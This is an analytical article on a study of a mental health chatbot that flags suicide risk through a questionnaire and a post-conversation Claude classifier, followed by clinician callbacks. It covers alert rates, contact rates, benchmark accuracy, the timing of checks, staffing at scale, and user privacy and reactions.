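Phase 1, in April 2026, relied only on the PHQ-9, a standard depression questionnaire that participants completed in the app. Its ninth question asks how often in the past two weeks they have had thoughts of being better off dead or of hurting themselves. If a participant gave any answer other than "not at all", the app showed them crisis numbers and alerted a team of clinicians. The first available clinician then phoned the participant.

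The clinician asked the four Ask Suicide-Screening Questions (ASQ), which cover recent suicidal thoughts and past attempts. A yes to any of them is a positive result and leads to a fifth question about whether the person is having thoughts of killing themselves right now. A yes to the fifth question makes the result "acute positive".

Phase 2, in July, recruited a new group with at least mild symptoms of depression or anxiety, to provide enough disclosures to study. It kept the questionnaire and added a classifier. After each conversation, Claude Opus 4.7 read the complete transcript and looked for evidence of suicidal thoughts, current or imminent self-harm, or imminent harm to others. If it found any, the clinicians got an alert. They now worked around the clock on weekdays and could text as well as phone.

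This cascade has no cheap pre-screen for conversations, and its last stage is a person who gathers new evidence by talking to the user.

### When earlier conversations count

The classifier also received records of earlier alerts, Sona's stored memories of the user, and summaries of up to five previous conversations. It could use these to interpret the new conversation, but could raise an alert only if the new conversation contained supporting evidence.

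Without this rule, someone who disclosed suicidal thoughts once might set off an alert after every later chat about sleep or work, because the disclosure would still be in the summaries. An error in a summary could also lead to a phone call. The rule lets the clinician find the reason for an alert in a single transcript.

The rule works badly when risk builds over weeks through small signs. Suppose the man with the lease and the savings account raised each matter in a separate conversation, a few days apart. By the time he asked for the card, the summaries might show the pattern, but the classifier could raise an alert only if it counted the card itself as evidence. Five summaries also cover little time for a heavy user. The rule should do no harm in a case like the one the Raines allege, because a user who keeps writing about suicide provides new evidence each time.

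OpenAI's safety summaries do use information from earlier conversations, but only to adjust ChatGPT's replies, where a mistake does less harm than an unnecessary call. An operator could combine the two approaches by having the chatbot ask a question based on old evidence, but requiring new evidence before a clinician phones.

### What the clinicians found

| | Phase 1 | Phase 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants screened | 624 | 650 |
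| Alerts | 81 | 284 |
| Participants with an alert | 81 (13%) | 172 (26.5%) |
| Participants reached | 25 (31%) | 73 (42%) |
| Average time from alert to first attempt | 11.2 minutes | 11.5 minutes |
| Completed ASQ assessments | 22 | 71 |
| Positive, including acute | 7 (32%) | 41 (58%) |
| Acute positive | 0 | 1 |

The clinicians responded about as fast as the crisis specialists at Cerebral. However, the phase 2 average covers only 91 of the 284 alerts. The longest wait among those 91 was 58 minutes, so the average probably leaves out the 11 alerts that arrived at weekends.

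Clinicians often called without getting an answer. Text messages seem to have helped, since they account for 28 of the 98 successful contacts in phase 2. The share of participants reached rose from 31% to 42%, but this exaggerates the improvement, because a participant in phase 2 could trigger several alerts, giving clinicians several chances to reach them. Clinicians made contact after 35% of the alerts in that phase.

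The 58% in the table is the share of completed assessments that were positive, not the share of alerts that were correct. Three-quarters of the phase 2 alerts never led to a completed assessment. A positive result can also reflect an old suicide attempt, as it did for two of the seven people in phase 1, who denied current suicidal thoughts. Some people with a negative result may not have wanted to confide in a stranger on the phone.

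In the one acute case, the response depended on reaching the participant. The participant triggered a questionnaire alert at the start of phase 2, but the clinicians could not reach them by phone, email or text. A month later the participant triggered another questionnaire alert, replied by text, and disclosed current suicidal thoughts and a concrete plan. The clinician called the county crisis service, and police visited. The participant denied any intent to die and did not go to hospital.

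The study cannot show whether the calls helped. In phase 2, 54% of those who had screened positive and returned after 30 days no longer reported such thoughts, but there was no comparison group. In phase 1 the figure was 47%, although the clinicians had reached fewer people.

### Chat compared with the questionnaire

The questionnaire produced 234 of the phase 2 alerts and the classifier produced 50. Of the 172 participants with an alert, 133 had already screened positive at the start, so the classifier found at most 39 people whom the first questionnaire had missed. A direct question can identify people who would never raise the subject with a chatbot. The question is also easy to screen positive on, because it covers passive thoughts of being better off dead.

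But a questionnaire applies only to the day someone completes it, while the classifier covers the weeks in between. Eight of the classifier's 50 alerts (16%) came at a weekend, compared with 1.3% of the questionnaire's. Operators can schedule questionnaires for working hours, but users can make disclosures at any time, so a service that monitors chats needs clinicians every day.

Clinicians completed assessments after 42% of chat alerts and 21% of questionnaire alerts, perhaps because people who have just talked about suicide are more willing to discuss it. Glasner and colleagues do not report the assessment results for the two kinds of alert separately, so it is unclear which kind was more often right.

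The Sona study tested the classifier on CRADLE-Dialogue, a benchmark from *Expert-Level Crisis Detection in Mental Health Conversations* (Byun, Lott and colleagues, 2026). GPT-5 wrote the benchmark's 600 conversations from Reddit posts, and mental health professionals labelled them. The classifier flagged all 58 conversations with ongoing active suicidal thoughts and only 2 of the 309 with no current sign of crisis. Nearly half of those 309 must have described a past crisis, so they were not all easy to classify.

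The test left out the other 233 conversations, which include passive suicidal thoughts, self-harm and ambiguous warning signs. I expect most of the errors to occur in these cases. Each conversation also stands alone, so the benchmark cannot test the rule about earlier records.

Clinicians also searched the chats of participants who had triggered an alert and found no missed cases of active suicidal thoughts. They did not search the chats of the other 478 participants, and Glasner and colleagues acknowledge that the rate of missed disclosures is unknown.

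### Waiting until the conversation ends

A classifier that waits can use later messages to interpret earlier ones. In one example from Byun and colleagues, a user mentions that a girlfriend brought bandages and covered all the user's cuts. Five of six models immediately labelled this as self-harm, although the user had not yet explained the cuts. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an F1 score of 57% when it had to identify the exact turn at which a risk appeared, and 70% when it only had to identify the risks in the whole conversation. (The first task is stricter, because a correct label one turn early counts as an error.)

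Waiting also limits the model to one decision per conversation, which avoids the extra false alarms that repeated checks cause. The model reads each message only once, which lowers the cost of using an expensive model.

Long transcripts can still cause errors. In *Conversational trajectory degrades large language model detection of suicidal ideation*, Kalinich, Luccarelli and colleagues (2026) inserted 400 statements at different points in transcripts and asked 49 models which statements showed suicidal thoughts. The models did worse after 200 turns than at the start, while clinicians did equally well at both points, but eight of nine proprietary models still outperformed the clinicians at 200 turns. Repeating the instructions restored most of the lost performance in therapy transcripts, and an operator can easily do this by adding them again after the transcript.

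The check comes too late to change the conversation. If a user disclosed a plan five minutes into a 40-minute chat, the classifier would run 35 minutes later, and the first call would come about 12 minutes after that. Until then, the user would depend on the chatbot. Sona had instructions to respond to direct disclosures and to ask a direct safety question when indirect signs, such as giving away possessions and sudden calm, occurred together. The study did not measure how reliably Sona did this.

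In *Building safety into mental health AI*, Glasner describes a product that screens every conversation in real time and picks up signals from tone and pacing. The classifier in the Sona study read a transcript after the conversation, so it did neither.

People can intervene sooner if they are already present, but this requires a moderator in every chat. Supportiv runs small group chats in which a trained moderator takes part and a small language model flags possible suicidal messages. *Effectiveness of Hybrid AI and Human Suicide Detection Within Digital Peer Support* (2026), a study by the company's current and former employees, found that moderators began asking about active suicidal thoughts an average of 71 seconds after a flag. Moderators judged only 46% of the flags correct, but a false flag led to little more than a question in the chat.

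Sona could keep using the later check to decide whom to call and add a check during the conversation, as Sword Health does, to improve the chatbot's reply.

### Clinicians needed for 100,000 conversations a day

Glasner and colleagues do not report the total number of conversations, so the alert rate per conversation has to be an estimate. The 99 phase 2 participants whom clinicians never reached had 546 conversations after their first alert, or about 5.5 each. If all 650 participants averaged 5.5, there were about 3,575 conversations, and the classifier flagged

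50 / 3,575 ≈ 1.4%.

The true average could be quite different. *User Experience and Early Clinical Outcomes of a Mental Wellness Chatbot* reports a pilot of another chatbot, in which participants were given incentives to use it. The median was 7 sessions in two weeks, or about 14 in four weeks. The table shows how the estimate changes, assuming that each alert takes 15 minutes of a clinician's time, including repeat calls and records.

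| Conversations per participant in the study | Share flagged | Alerts per day | Clinician hours per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.6% | 2,560 | 640 |
| 5.5 | 1.4% | 1,400 | 350 |
| 14 | 0.55% | 550 | 140 |

The middle estimate would require about 61 full-time clinicians to cover seven days a week, before allowing for holidays and quiet periods. Responding within 11 minutes would take more clinicians, because alerts do not arrive evenly. If the service also used the questionnaire as often as the study did, it would produce about 7,900 alerts a day and need nearly 350 clinicians. A general service should have a lower alert rate, since phase 2 excluded people without symptoms.

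Many of the chat alerts could be false. At the benchmark's false-positive rate of 2 in 309, there would be about 650 false alerts a day, nearly half the alerts in the middle estimate. However, ordinary chats should be easier to recognize as safe than accounts of past crises.

Glasner and colleagues suggest giving the ASQ in the app and reserving immediate calls for acute results. In phase 2, 1 of 71 assessments was acute. At that rate, 1,400 alerts a day would include about 20 acute cases, although the confidence interval runs from about 1 to 106. Questions in the app might also reach people who don't answer the phone, since 55 of the 99 unreached participants had at least one more conversation with Sona. But people may answer an app differently from a clinician, and nobody has tested this approach.

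Another way to limit the work is to review only alerts that could lead to a specific action. ChatGPT's notifications to trusted contacts work this way, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026). Trained staff review every case before a notification goes out and aim to do so within an hour. Because users must opt in, staff review far fewer conversations than if the feature covered everyone.

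### How users react to alerts and calls

Glasner and colleagues interviewed seven participants after an alert. Several found the call reassuring, and one said it had increased their respect for the app. Another was not in crisis and had been "just talking about my history", but found the quick response heartwarming. These reactions are encouraging, but the clinicians had reached all seven, and people who ignored the calls may feel differently.

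Some participants were surprised to get a call, even though they remembered the app's warning that they might. One participant felt uneasy about giving an emergency contact's number to an unexpected caller.

In *Views of People With Psychosis About Algorithm-Based Relapse Prediction and Data Sharing*, participants who expected a clinician to check each alert thought false alerts were a relatively minor problem, because they could say they were fine. They were thinking of their own mental health teams, and a call from a familiar nurse is easier to accept than one from a stranger.

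Clinicians may also underestimate how unwelcome an intervention can be. In *Beyond the Single Turn*, Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026) asked 53 people to rate the effect of chatbots refusing or redirecting requests for mental health support, on a scale from 1 (extremely harmful) to 7 (extremely helpful). Ratings averaged 4.07 among mental health professionals and 3.64 among users. With so small a sample, the gap could easily be due to chance, and the examples came mostly from bad experiences people had posted online. Still, an operator should ask users as well as clinicians whether its false alerts are harmless.

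Human review also means that someone may learn what a user told a chatbot in private. In *Exploring User Security and Privacy Attitudes and Concerns* (2025), 13 of 21 people who used chatbots for mental health support said a main concern was unwanted sharing of their chats with employers, insurers or other third parties. Pelago sells Sona to employers and health plans, so Sona's users have particular reason to ask who can see an alert. OpenAI's notifications to trusted contacts include only the general reason for concern, not the conversation.

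Fear of a call can also make detection worse, because a classifier cannot detect thoughts that users choose not to write down. Glasner and colleagues note that some participants may have hidden suicidal thoughts because they knew a clinician might call if they answered honestly, and that others may have avoided the calls on purpose. One participant suggested a separate page at sign-up, outside the terms of service, stating plainly that someone might call.
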